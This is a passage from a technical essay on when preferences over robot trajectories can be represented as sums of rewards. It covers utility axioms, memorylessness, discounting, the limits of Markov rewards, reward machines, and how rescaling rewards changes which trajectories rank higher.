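$$A \succsim B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_h A(h)\,u(h) \ge \sum_h B(h)\,u(h)$$

Here $A(h)$ is the probability of trajectory $h$ under lottery $A$. The only other utilities that do this are $a + b\,u$ with $b > 0$, so utility is an interval scale. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof.

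The idea of the proof is simple when there are finitely many trajectories. We give the best trajectory a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every other trajectory is exactly as good as some gamble between these two, and its utility is the chance of getting the best one in that gamble. By independence, we can replace each trajectory in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. This turns the lottery into a single gamble between the best and worst trajectories, in which the chance of the best is the lottery's average utility. One lottery is therefore better than another when its average utility is higher.

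In the crossing example, this procedure determines the utility of *injured, idle*, which the ranking of sure trajectories left open. We set the scale by giving *delivered, delivered* a utility of 2 and *idle, delivered* a utility of 1, then ask the company what chance of *injured, idle* would make the hasty policy exactly as good as the cautious one. If it answers one in 50, the utility of *injured, idle* is −48, because 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 48 = 1. An answer of one in 42 would give −40, and one in 102 would give −100. So the engineer who typed −100 to mean "very bad" was in effect answering one in 102.

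What the theorem doesn't provide is a sum over steps. We can always force the utility into that form by defining the reward of a step $t$ after a history $h$ as the utility it adds:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where $h \cdot t$ means $h$ followed by $t$. Adding these rewards along a trajectory gives back its utility. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward hypothesis is then trivially true, but the rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. For the company with the square-root score, a good day earns 1 after a bad day and 0.41 after a good one. For a Markov reward we need a further condition on preferences.

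### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add the condition that the past doesn't affect comparisons between futures. For any trajectory $\tau$ and any lotteries $L$ and $M$ that can follow it,

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \quad\text{if and only if}\quad L \succsim M$$

They call this memorylessness and compare it to Koopmans's stationarity. Memorylessness is much more demanding because it covers lotteries as well as sure trajectories. The square-root company satisfies stationarity but violates memorylessness. Suppose it can have *good, bad* for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of two good days and a 40% chance of two bad ones. The company turns down the gamble, which has an expected score of 0.85, against 1 for the sure trajectory. If a good day comes before either option, the expected score of the gamble is 1.44, against 1.41 for the sure trajectory, and the company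 accepts the gamble.

Together with the four axioms, memorylessness implies that every step $t$ has two numbers, a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$, such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$$

To prove this, let $u_t(L) = u(t \cdot L)$ be the utility of the future $L$ when the step $t$ comes before it. Taking expectations of $u_t$ ranks the futures after $t$, and by memorylessness this is the same ranking that $u$ gives without $t$. Two utilities that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit, so $u_t = r(t) + m(t)\,u$ with $m(t) > 0$. The empty trajectory, in which nothing happens, gets a utility of 0.

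Applying the equation repeatedly to a three-step trajectory gives

$$u(t_1, t_2, t_3) = r(t_1) + m(t_1)\,r(t_2) + m(t_1)\,m(t_2)\,r(t_3)$$

This looks like a discounted return, except that each step has its own multiplier, which may exceed 1. The product score fits this pattern. Subtracting 1 from it changes no comparison and gives $k$ good days a utility of $2^k - 1$. A good day then has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 2, since $2^{k+1} - 1 = 1 + 2\,(2^k - 1)$, and a bad day has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1.

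With multipliers, adding a good day can make things worse. Suppose a day with an injury has a reward of −5 and a multiplier of 1. An injury day alone is worth −5, but a good day followed by an injury day is worth 1 − 10 = −9, because the good day doubles the weight of the injury. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) derived additive, multiplicative and mixed forms of utility from conditions related to memorylessness, and proved that if utility has no upper or lower bound, either some preferences reverse in this way or the additive form holds.

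Memorylessness is still enough for planning. Because $m(t)$ is positive, whichever future was best before the step is still best after it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, as long as the values of endless trajectories exist, some optimal policy depends only on the current state of the world, so a robot can act optimally without memory even if its utility isn't a sum.

### Additivity

To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. For any trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that end in the same state, any futures $L$ and $M$, any other lotteries $N$ and $K$, and any probability $p$,

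$$(1-p)\,N + p\,(\tau_1 \cdot L) \;\succsim\; (1-p)\,K + p\,(\tau_1 \cdot M)$$

must hold exactly when it holds with $\tau_2$ in place of $\tau_1$.

$N$ and $K$ may differ, so the company might prefer $L$ to $M$ but $K$ to $N$. Its overall preference then depends on how large each advantage is. Memorylessness prevents the past from changing which of $L$ and $M$ is better, and additivity also prevents it from changing how much better.

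We can see why $m(t)$ must be 1 from a comparison that looks empty. Let $\varepsilon$ be the empty trajectory and $h$ any trajectory that isn't exactly as good as $\varepsilon$. An even chance of $h$ or $\varepsilon$ is as good as an even chance of $\varepsilon$ or $h$, because they are the same lottery. By additivity, the tie survives if we put a step $t$ in front of the first item on each side:

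$$\tfrac12 (t \cdot h) + \tfrac12\, \varepsilon \;\sim\; \tfrac12\, t + \tfrac12\, h$$

Doubling both sides' utilities gives $r(t) + m(t)\,u(h) = r(t) + u(h)$, so $m(t) = 1$. If $t$ and $h$ are both good days, the tie means an even chance of two good days or nothing is exactly as good as one good day for certain.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that discounting is still possible with a multiplier of 1. If the robot's work has a 10% chance of ending after every step, a later reward counts only if the robot is still working by then. The expected plain sum then equals the expected return with a discount factor of 0.9.

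They concede that additivity is hard to interpret, and mention a simpler condition from a 1976 chapter by R. F. Meyer that can take its place alongside memorylessness:

$$\tfrac12 (\tau_1 \cdot \tau_3) + \tfrac12 (\tau_2 \cdot \tau_4) \;\sim\; \tfrac12 (\tau_1 \cdot \tau_4) + \tfrac12 (\tau_2 \cdot \tau_3)$$

Under this condition, swapping the endings of two equally likely trajectories doesn't change how much a person values the gamble. When each of the four pieces is a single day, this is the choice between matched and mixed days that opened this section. That choice therefore tests the condition that separates a sum from other utilities. People can answer it without knowing any theory, so it is a better question to ask a company than whether additivity or double cancellation holds.

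The test works even without memorylessness. Suppose a day has a morning $a$ and an afternoon $x$, and choose a standard morning $a_0$ and a standard afternoon $x_0$ for comparison. If the company doesn't mind such swaps, then

$$u(a, x) = u(a, x_0) + u(a_0, x) - u(a_0, x_0)$$

so the utility is a number for the morning plus a number for the afternoon. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* proved the general result for any number of components. It needs neither double cancellation nor solvability, because probabilities supply the fine grading that a robot's few events lack.

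### Temporal indifference

Bowling and colleagues look for a condition that covers discounting directly. They start from the observation that preferences over lotteries can express how much better one thing is than another. Suppose that $A$ is better than $B$ by $\alpha$ times as much as $C$ is better than $D$. In utilities,

$$u(A) - u(B) = \alpha\,\big(u(C) - u(D)\big)$$

Move the negative terms to the other side and divide by $1 + \alpha$:

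$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}\,u(A) + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,u(D) = \tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}\,u(B) + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,u(C)$$

The weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery, and the equation means that the person is indifferent between the two lotteries. We can state this indifference without using utilities.

Discounting means that a step $t$ shrinks the difference between the futures that follow it. The company should prefer $t \cdot A$ to $t \cdot B$ by $\gamma(t)$ times as much as it prefers $A$ to $B$. Writing this as a tie gives the axiom of temporal $\gamma$-indifference:

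$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A$$

for all lotteries $A$ and $B$, with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, the lotteries are even chances. One of two futures will come after a delay of one step, and the company doesn't care which. If $\gamma(t) = 0.9$, the weights are about 53% and 47%. Let $A$ be a delivery and $B$ and $t$ idle steps. A 53% chance of a delivery one step late is then as good as a 47% chance of one on time.

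Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four others exactly when there is a Markov reward $r$ with

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

To derive the equation, take $A = h$ and let $B$ be the empty trajectory, whose utility we set to 0. The tie then becomes $u(t \cdot h) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, and we define $r(t)$ as $u(t)$. Conversely, the equation implies that $u(t \cdot h) - \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ equals $r(t)$ for every $h$. Setting this expression equal for any two trajectories and rearranging gives the axiom.

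The argument relies on comparing trajectories of different lengths. Someone has to say how a day's work compares with no work at all, and it isn't obvious that a company has such preferences. Meyer's swaps avoid this problem when all the trajectories have the same length, but then they show only that every step has the same multiplier, not whether that multiplier is 1 or 0.9.

Given the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the three conditions differ only in the multipliers they allow. The last column lists some utilities for $k$ good days that satisfy each:

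| Condition | Multiplier of a step | Possible utilities for $k$ good days |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | Any positive number | $k$, $\;2^k - 1$, $\;2 - 2^{1-k}$ |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | From 0 to 1 | $k$, $\;2 - 2^{1-k}$ |
| Additivity | 1 | $k$ |

The utility $2 - 2^{1-k}$ comes from giving a good day a reward of 1 and a multiplier (the discount) of 0.5, and a bad day a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Two good days are then worth 1.5, so the company prefers the mixed days, which are worth 1, to the alternative, which is worth 0.75. These preferences satisfy all five of Bowling and colleagues' axioms, have a Markov reward and rank sure trajectories by their number of good days, yet they don't maximise the expected number of good days. The theorem guarantees that a sum of rewards can represent preferences that satisfy the axioms only if we let the discount depend on the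 step.

Bowling and colleagues say that temporal indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ can be any non-negative number. However, their proof assumes that $\gamma(t)$ is positive, and the equivalence fails when it is 0. After a step with $\gamma(t) = 0$, later rewards don't count, so all futures are equally good, whereas memorylessness requires the better future to stay better. This exception is useful because the framework marks the end of an episode, such as a finished game, by setting $\gamma(t)$ to 0.

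The theorem covers trajectories of finite length, so applying it to robots that work indefinitely requires one more assumption. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, its lottery over trajectories is always at least as good. Abel and Ho call this rule natural but only one choice among several. The rule can leave policies unranked. Suppose one robot delivers at steps 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and another at steps 2, 3, 6, 7 and so on. Without discounting, each robot keeps overtaking the other, so the rule ranks neither as at least as good as the other, even though the company can compare them after any given number of steps.

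### Discounts that depend on the step

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asked whether a rational agent must use a fixed discount factor rather than one that depends on the step. In the main example, someone walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. The walker can jump down a level but can't climb back up, and routes with jumps have utilities too. None of these preferences seems irrational, but with a fixed discount factor, no assignment of one reward to each path fits them all. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the rewards that fit the routes with jumps put two of the three level paths in the wrong order.

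Pitis applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to pairs of a starting state and a policy instead of to trajectories, because a trajectory shows what happened but not what could have happened. If the hasty robot drives through the crossing and happens to injure nobody, its trajectory is *delivered, delivered*, which is the best possible one. Someone judging that trajectory has to decide whether to count the risk the robot took. Judging the policy avoids this problem, though Pitis admits that people rarely face choices between such pairs, since in practice an agent only compares policies from its current state.

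The result depends mainly on two of the further axioms. Under the first, policies that produce the same course of events must rank equally, even if they would act differently in situations that never arise. Under the second, which Pitis calls dynamic consistency, the agent must rank its plans the same way before taking an action as just after taking it. As with memorylessness, the result is a reward plus a positive multiple of what follows. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe their own theorem as a simpler way to reach it.

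The multiplier may exceed 1 here. Earlier work by Meyer and by Epstein ruled this out by assuming that utility stays bounded on every conceivable trajectory. Pitis requires only that the distant future eventually stops mattering under any policy. An investment is a natural example of a multiplier above 1. Suppose a robot's ordinary work earns a reward of 10 per step and halves the weight of everything after it, so that working forever is worth 20. An upgrade that gives a reward of −25 and doubles the weight of the future would be worth −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, which is less than 20, so the robot should skip it. If the future were worth 30, upgrading would be worth 35, and the robot should do it. A robot that could upgrade over and over would violate Pitis's requirement, because the weights would grow without limit.

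Pitis also proved that for any preferences of this kind, there is a reward function with a fixed discount below 1 that gives the optimal policy its true utility. This is reassuring if a robot learns to act optimally, but most trained robots don't. The value this reward function gives their policies can differ from the true utility.

### Weakening independence

Two papers from 2026 change the axioms. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable. The resulting policies sometimes choose every action, but choose better actions more often. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that the bonus violates independence. Suppose a robot can choose between two actions that are each worth 1. Independence implies that a lottery over them is also worth 1, but with a standard bonus the choice is worth about 1.69.

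Pitis's solution is to apply independence only to chance events in the world and to use other axioms where the agent chooses. One of these requires that the odds between two actions don't depend on which other actions are available. The bonus then measures how much the agent values choosing for itself over having the outcome imposed. Pitis acknowledges that the axioms don't explain why choice should be valuable in itself. A company that cares only about parcels and injuries has no reason to value its robot's freedom at 0.69, so for such a company the bonus is better understood as an aid to training than as part of the goal.

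The axiom about odds also fails when some options are near copies of one another. If a language model can give one answer in ten paraphrases or a different answer in one wording, and all eleven options are equally good, it gives the ten paraphrases together 91% of the probability.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives up both independence and memorylessness, so that a person's attitude to risk may depend on their wealth or on what they have become used to. Completeness, transitivity, continuity and a form of dynamic consistency remain, along with conditions that separate current consumption from risks about the future. Under a further technical assumption, these are enough to evaluate a plan one step at a time, working backwards from the end:

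$$U(\text{now}) = W\big(\text{consumption now},\; M(\text{utilities of what may follow})\big)$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, $M$ is the expected value and $W$ adds the reward to the discounted value of the future. Haskell allows many other choices of $M$ and $W$, and lets both depend on the past. The paper constructs the smallest record of the past that this calculation needs. For example, the company with the square-root score would only need to record the number of good days it has had.

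## Whether a step's reward may depend on what came before

A company that keeps a record of the past can let its rewards depend on that record. If rewards can depend on the whole record, every utility can be written as a sum, because each step's reward can be the utility it adds to everything before it. This works even for the nine days that no fixed values could rank. Suppose every morning earns 0 and every afternoon earns the rank of the whole day. A fair afternoon earns 3 after a poor morning, 5 after a fair one and 7 after a good one, and the sums rank all nine days correctly.

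If a step's reward may depend on what came before, the reward hypothesis excludes only preferences that break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because these have no utility to start from. History-dependent rewards may also be useless in practice. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing them can take a complete memory of the past, which both a robot and an observer may lack. The hypothesis therefore makes an interesting claim only if rewards are restricted, usually by requiring them to be Markov.

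### Tasks without a Markov reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks rewards can still express under this restriction. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants but can convey it to a learner, Bob, only through rewards. She may want to specify a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies (possibly with some pairs left unranked), or an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as one that favours reaching a goal safely within thirty steps. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments.

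Suppose a robot shuttles between two buildings. At each one it turns left or right, and either turn takes it to the other building. To wear the robot's wheels evenly, the company wants it to turn left at one building and right at the other, but doesn't mind which is which. The policies *left, right* and *right, left* are acceptable, while *left, left* and *right, right* are not.

Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first building, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ those at the second. With a discount factor $\gamma$, policies rank by the value of one round trip. For *left, right* to beat *left, left*, and for *right, left* to beat *right, right*, we need

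$$L_1 + \gamma R_2 > L_1 + \gamma L_2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_1 + \gamma L_2 > R_1 + \gamma R_2$$

The first inequality requires $R_2 > L_2$ and the second requires $L_2 > R_2$, so no rewards satisfy both, whatever the discount factor. These preferences violate step independence because the better turn at the second building depends on the turn at the first.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the general reason. A policy's expected return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. Averaging these frequencies over the two acceptable policies gives equally many left and right turns at each building, and the two unacceptable policies have the same average frequencies. Every Markov reward must therefore give both pairs the same average expected return. Miura proved that a Markov reward can place all acceptable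 policies above some threshold and all others below it exactly when no mixture of the acceptable policies has the same frequencies as a mixture of the others.

Miura also shows a solution that doesn't redefine the state. Each right turn earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The four policies then have totals of 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10, and the acceptable policies are those with totals between 2 and 8. A lower and an upper limit therefore separate the acceptable policies from the others, which maximising one total can't do. However, limits on expected totals can violate independence, as the 1% limit on injuries did.

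Abel and Ho later overstated the 2021 theorem by summarising it as holding in every finite environment. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest always works.

### How common the failures are

To estimate how often this happens, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, usually with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually two policies per set, and used linear programming to look for a reward. Their strict standard required all acceptable policies to tie for best, while their lenient one required only that each acceptable policy beat every unacceptable one.

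Some tasks can meet the lenient standard but not the strict one. If the shuttling robot may do anything except turn right at both buildings, a reward of 1 for each left turn meets the lenient standard. The strict standard can't be met, because any reward that makes the three acceptable policies tie also makes *right, right* tie with them.

In nearly all settings, some of the random tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks that had one was clearly higher under the lenient standard, and it fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew larger or the policies in them became less alike. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to their environments.

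We can work out the share by hand for four states and three actions, which give 81 policies and 3,240 pairs. Suppose every policy visits every state. If two optimal policies differ in more than one state, any policy that combines their actions is also optimal. So for two policies to be the only optimal ones, they must differ in a single state, which is true of 324 pairs, or 10%.

Neither this count nor the experiment shows how often real designers will fail. Two policies drawn at random usually have no common purpose, but a company finds policies acceptable for a reason, which may be easy to reward. The experiment does show that the failures aren't confined to a few contrived puzzles. When a reward exists, the method finds it in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the problem), so a designer with a small, known environment can check whether there is one.

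### Two diagnoses

Bowling and colleagues trace the counterexamples to two causes. The wheel-wear task breaks their fifth axiom, temporal indifference, under which an earlier step may shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse which one is preferred. The company prefers a right turn after a left turn, and a left turn after a right turn. Under the axiom, it would therefore have to prefer each turn to the other when no turn came before, which is a contradiction.

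The other kind of counterexample concerns situations that never arise. Suppose the company accepts only a robot that turns back at a gate, and so never enters the yard behind it, but *would* turn left if it were in the yard. A robot that also turns back but would turn right in the yard produces the same trajectories, so no reward can distinguish the two. Bowling and colleagues think the fault lies in the task, because they hold that goals are about outcomes and that policies with the same outcomes are equally good. They argue that if a goal could be any list of approved behaviour, achieving it would take no intelligence beyond carrying out the list.

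This is convincing for the yard, but people do care about what a machine would do in an emergency that hasn't happened. Such an emergency usually has some small probability, so the two policies lead to different lotteries. A designer can also occasionally start the robot in the yard during training, so that its behaviour there affects the expected return.

### Caution about the total

A company may also be cautious about the total itself. The company with the square-root score turned down a gamble at the start and accepted the same gamble after a good day, so the right choice depended on what it had already accumulated. An engineer might hope to produce this caution by adjusting the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that this can't work if the discount factor is fixed at 0.5 or more. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable endless trajectories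 alike, their returns satisfy

$$G_1 = a + b\,G_2 \qquad (b > 0)$$

and therefore rank all lotteries alike too. No Markov reward has a return equal to the square root, the logarithm or any other curved function of a given return, apart from trivial cases.

When the discount factor is at least 0.5, the discounted sums of endless sequences of 0s and 1s fill the whole range from 0 to the maximum. This creates many exact ties between trajectories, which a standard sequence needs to measure value. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the result also holds below 0.5, but designers rarely use such low values.

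The result has two limits. First, it does not apply when the environment branches like a tree, so that only one route leads to each state, and the robot earns nothing more after reaching the end of a branch. Each state then determines the whole past, so rewards can produce any curve. Skalse and Abate reply that an engineer would have to know the environment in detail to write these rewards, and that the rewards would not work in other environments. Second, the result assumes a fixed discount. If the discount may depend on the step, some cautious utilities have a Markov reward, such as the earlier $2 - 2^{1-k}$ for $k$ good days.

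### Being able to return

Some instructions are about what a robot is able to do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The robot doesn't have to return, but it must never enter a state from which it can't return.

Two warehouses have the same floor plan, but in one of them the loading bay door locks behind the robot. In both, the robot enters the bay, delivers a parcel and stays there until its shift ends. If we record only positions and actions, the two trajectories are identical, yet the company is content with only one of them. Remembering more of the past doesn't help, because the pasts are identical too. To distinguish the two cases, the record must include whether the door locks.

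Skalse and Abate proved that every modal task has a suitable Markov reward in each particular environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the modal part makes no difference. For example, an engineer who knows a warehouse can list the places a robot can't return from and penalise entering them. Skalse and Abate object that this is laborious, and that reinforcement learning is meant to let a robot learn in surroundings nobody has mapped.

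So even when a task is modal, a reward may still represent the company's preferences about one warehouse. But that reward, unlike the instruction, doesn't carry over to new places. This difference matters most when a robot trains in a simulation and then works in the real world. If accidents are rarer in the simulation than in reality, a robot that has learned to keep away from places where an accident is *possible* is safer than one that has learned only to avoid accidents.

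Abel and colleagues found that ordinary tasks can have the same problem. They describe two environments in which the same policies are acceptable. Each environment has a suitable reward, but no single reward suits both. Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, though they suspect similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action.

### Two discount factors

The combined reward may need to depend on earlier steps even when each objective has a Markov reward. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes a person who chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of the two returns. The two objectives could also belong to two owners of a robot, one impatient and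 one patient.

Seen from the first day, the options are worth:

| Day | Play | Work | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Play |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | Work |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.243 | Work |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.219 | Work |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever, for a total of 3.20. Working from the start gives 3.00, and playing for two days first gives 3.18. But if the person recalculates the returns on the second day, that day's options are again worth 0.5 and 0.3, so they play again. Someone who does this every day always plays, for a total of 1.00, the lowest of the four.

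No Markov reward represents the first day's preferences. Suppose one did, with a reward $r$ and a positive multiplier $m$ for a day of play, and let $W$ be the value of working forever. Since playing once is better than not playing, and also better than playing twice,

$$r + mW > W \quad\text{and}\quad r + mW > r + m\,(r + mW)$$

Subtracting $r$ from both sides of the second inequality and dividing by $m$ gives $W > r + mW$, which contradicts the first. The preferences violate memorylessness because a day of play reverses the preference between playing and working next.

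Pitis proved a general version. Suppose that each stakeholder and the group satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the group is indifferent whenever every stakeholder is. The group's value must then be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' values, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. With two stakeholders, comparing the values before and after a step gives

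$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the group's discount factor. If both weights differ from zero, all three discount factors must be equal. Economists had met the same conflict in decisions about consumption. According to *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016), Jackson and Yariv proved that when people discount differently, group preferences that respect unanimity are either inconsistent over time or those of a dictator.

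Pitis solves this by multiplying each stakeholder's weight by that stakeholder's discount factor after every step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9, so play is worth 0.25, work is worth 0.27, and the person works as planned. This requires keeping track of one extra number per objective. When the discount factors are constant, as here, keeping track of the date is enough, because the weights depend only on the date.

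The drawback is that the first day's preferences determine all later choices. After ten days the weight of play is about 0.3% of the weight of work and still falling, so the impatient owner soon has almost no influence. Pitis considers this a serious objection to insisting on consistency over long periods. One proposed compromise gradually reduces the influence of the old weights so that later preferences also count.

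### Putting the past into the state

The clock is one example of a general fix, which is to add whatever matters about the past to the description of the current state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and not yet received it. If the state includes whether a request is outstanding, the reward is Markov again. For the shuttling robot, it is enough to add the last turn to the state and reward the opposite one.

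A reward machine does this systematically. It has a small set of memory states and rules for how each event moves the machine between them and what reward the move earns. The coffee robot needs two memory states, *requested* and *not requested*. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that a robot can then learn a policy that depends on both its surroundings and the machine's current state. This restores the main practical advantage of Markov rewards, because standard algorithms work again and the robot needs no other memory to act optimally.

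The number of combined states depends on how much of the past matters. Suppose a robot moves among 100 places and serves ten customers. If only the number of customers served so far matters, there are 11 possible records and 1,100 combined states. If it matters which customers have been served, there are 1,024 records and 102,400 combined states. Keeping a complete history requires even more, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

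Learning with more states also takes more data. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) proves that the worst-case number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows slightly faster than the number of states. Recording which customers the robot has served could therefore multiply the data it needs by more than a thousand.

That estimate assumes the robot learns about each combined state on its own, which is wasteful because the streets are the same whichever customers it has served. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) presents QR-Max, which learns the surroundings separately from the memory rules, and proves that the method needs fewer samples.

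Some preferences depend on more history than any finite record can hold. If the company with the square-root score operates forever, it has to count good days without limit, but a reward machine has only finitely many memory states. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found none that is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise. Several of the alternatives can't express every task that reward machines can, and vice versa. The most expressive ways include arbitrary functions of the whole trajectory, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that no method can optimise these in general.

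If this repair lets engineers add anything to the state, they can add the entire past, and then every utility has a Markov reward for the same trivial reason as before. No counterexample could refute someone defending Markov rewards, because they could always enlarge the state to accommodate it.

Abel and Ho's view of rewards as a notation for preferences makes this less troubling. On their account, a preference doesn't determine any rewards until we have decided how rewards combine, and notations differ in what they can express and how easy they are to use. Enlarging the state lets the notation express more, and a large enough state lets it express any utility. Since this is true whatever people want, it tells us nothing about what they want.

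The size of the vocabulary needed does tell us something about the company's preferences. A record that leaves out part of the past is adequate only if the company ranks all lotteries over futures the same way after any two pasts with the same record. For example, if the number of served customers is enough, then whether the robot has served the hospital or the bakery makes no difference to any later choice. We can ask the company about that, and it may well disagree.

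## Which comparisons of reward totals survive a change of scale

Suppose the engineers have decided what the description of a step must include and have found rewards whose totals rank the company's trajectories correctly. Other rewards would usually rank them correctly too. The statement that one trajectory has a larger total than another is meaningful only if it is true for all of these rewards, so we need to know which other rewards the engineers could have chosen.

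Because a total combines several scales, we need to know how the scales are related as well as the scale type of each step. Roberts and colleagues call a statement about several scales meaningful if its truth doesn't change under separate admissible transformations of each scale. If the morning and the afternoon have unrelated scales, we can double the afternoon's numbers and leave the morning's alone, but if they have a common unit, we must double both.

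### Six kinds of scale

Let $x_t$ be the number for step $t$. In the table, every $a$ is positive and every $\varphi$ is strictly increasing. A natural zero is a zero point that cannot be chosen arbitrarily, such as a weight of zero kilograms.

| What the steps' numbers have | Admissible changes | Comparisons that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Their own order at each step | $\varphi_t(x_t)$ | Only those in which one trajectory is at least as good at every step |
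| Their own unit and own zero | $a_t x_t + b_t$ | The same |
| Their own unit and a natural zero | $a_t x_t$ | Also products of positive numbers over the same steps |
| A common unit and separate zeros | $a x_t + b_t$ | Sums over the same steps |
| A common unit and a shared arbitrary zero | $a x_t + b$ | Sums over equally many steps, and averages over any number |
| A common unit and a natural zero | $a x_t$ | All sums |

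Which row applies depends on what the company has compared. If it just sorts each hour's events from worst to best, only the order of that hour's numbers is meaningful. If it compares lotteries over one hour's events at a time, each hour gets a utility with its own unit and zero. Trade-offs between hours, which conjoint measurement relies on, supply a common unit but leave the zeros separate. Using one Markov reward for all steps gives the hours a common zero, and comparing trajectories of different lengths can determine where that zero is.

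To prove the second row, suppose trajectory $x$ has the larger number at step 1 and trajectory $y$ has the larger number at step 2. After a change of scale, the difference between their totals is

$$\sum_t (a_t x_t + b_t) - \sum_t (a_t y_t + b_t) = \sum_t a_t (x_t - y_t)$$

We can make $a_1$ so large that $x$ has the larger total, or $a_2$ so large that $y$ does. So neither total is meaningfully larger, and the same is true of any two trajectories that each do better than the other at some step.

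In the fourth row, every $a_t$ equals the same $a$, so the difference becomes $a\,(\sum_t x_t - \sum_t y_t)$. Since $a$ is positive, the sign can't change. The proof works only if both trajectories have the same steps, because otherwise some $b_t$ has nothing to cancel it.

Comparisons of averages don't depend on where a shared arbitrary zero is placed, because a change of scale turns every average $\bar{x}$ into $a\bar{x} + b$, however many numbers went into it. But averages can't always replace totals. If a company wants two parcels delivered, one worth 5 and the other worth 4, ranking by averages favors the wrong robot, because a robot that delivers the first parcel and stops has an average of 5, while a robot that delivers both has an average of only 4.5.

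### Trajectories of different lengths

Suppose the robot earns −1 for each step on the road and 5 for the step on which it delivers. The direct route takes two steps, −1 and 5. A detour takes six steps, five times −1 and then 5. An engineer who dislikes negative numbers adds a constant to every reward:

| Added to every step | Total for the direct route | Total for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
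| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |

Adding 2 per step raises the direct route's total by 4 and the detour's by 12. The robot now earns 1 for every step on the road, so it gets a higher total by staying there longer.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can't change a comparison if all trajectories have the same length and the discount factor is fixed, because every total changes by the same amount. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that with equal lengths, ranking by average reward agrees with ranking by the undiscounted total. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, adding 2 to every step raises every return by 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so again no comparison changes.

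However, even with discounting, adding a constant to every reward can change which route has the higher return if the task can end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route has a return of 3.5 and the detour has a return of −1.14. After the engineer adds 2 to each step's reward, the returns are 7.3 and 8.23, so the detour again has the higher return. The robot receives no rewards after the delivery, so it misses out on the extra rewards if it finishes early. To raise both returns equally, the engineer would have to keep giving the robot 2 per step forever after the delivery.

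If the discount depends on the step, adding a constant to every reward can change how even sequences of equal length compare. In the earlier example, a good day has a reward of 1 and halves the weight of what follows, while a bad day has a reward of 0 and leaves that weight unchanged. *Good, bad* and *bad, good* are both worth 1, but if we add 1 to every day's reward, they are worth 2.5 and 3.

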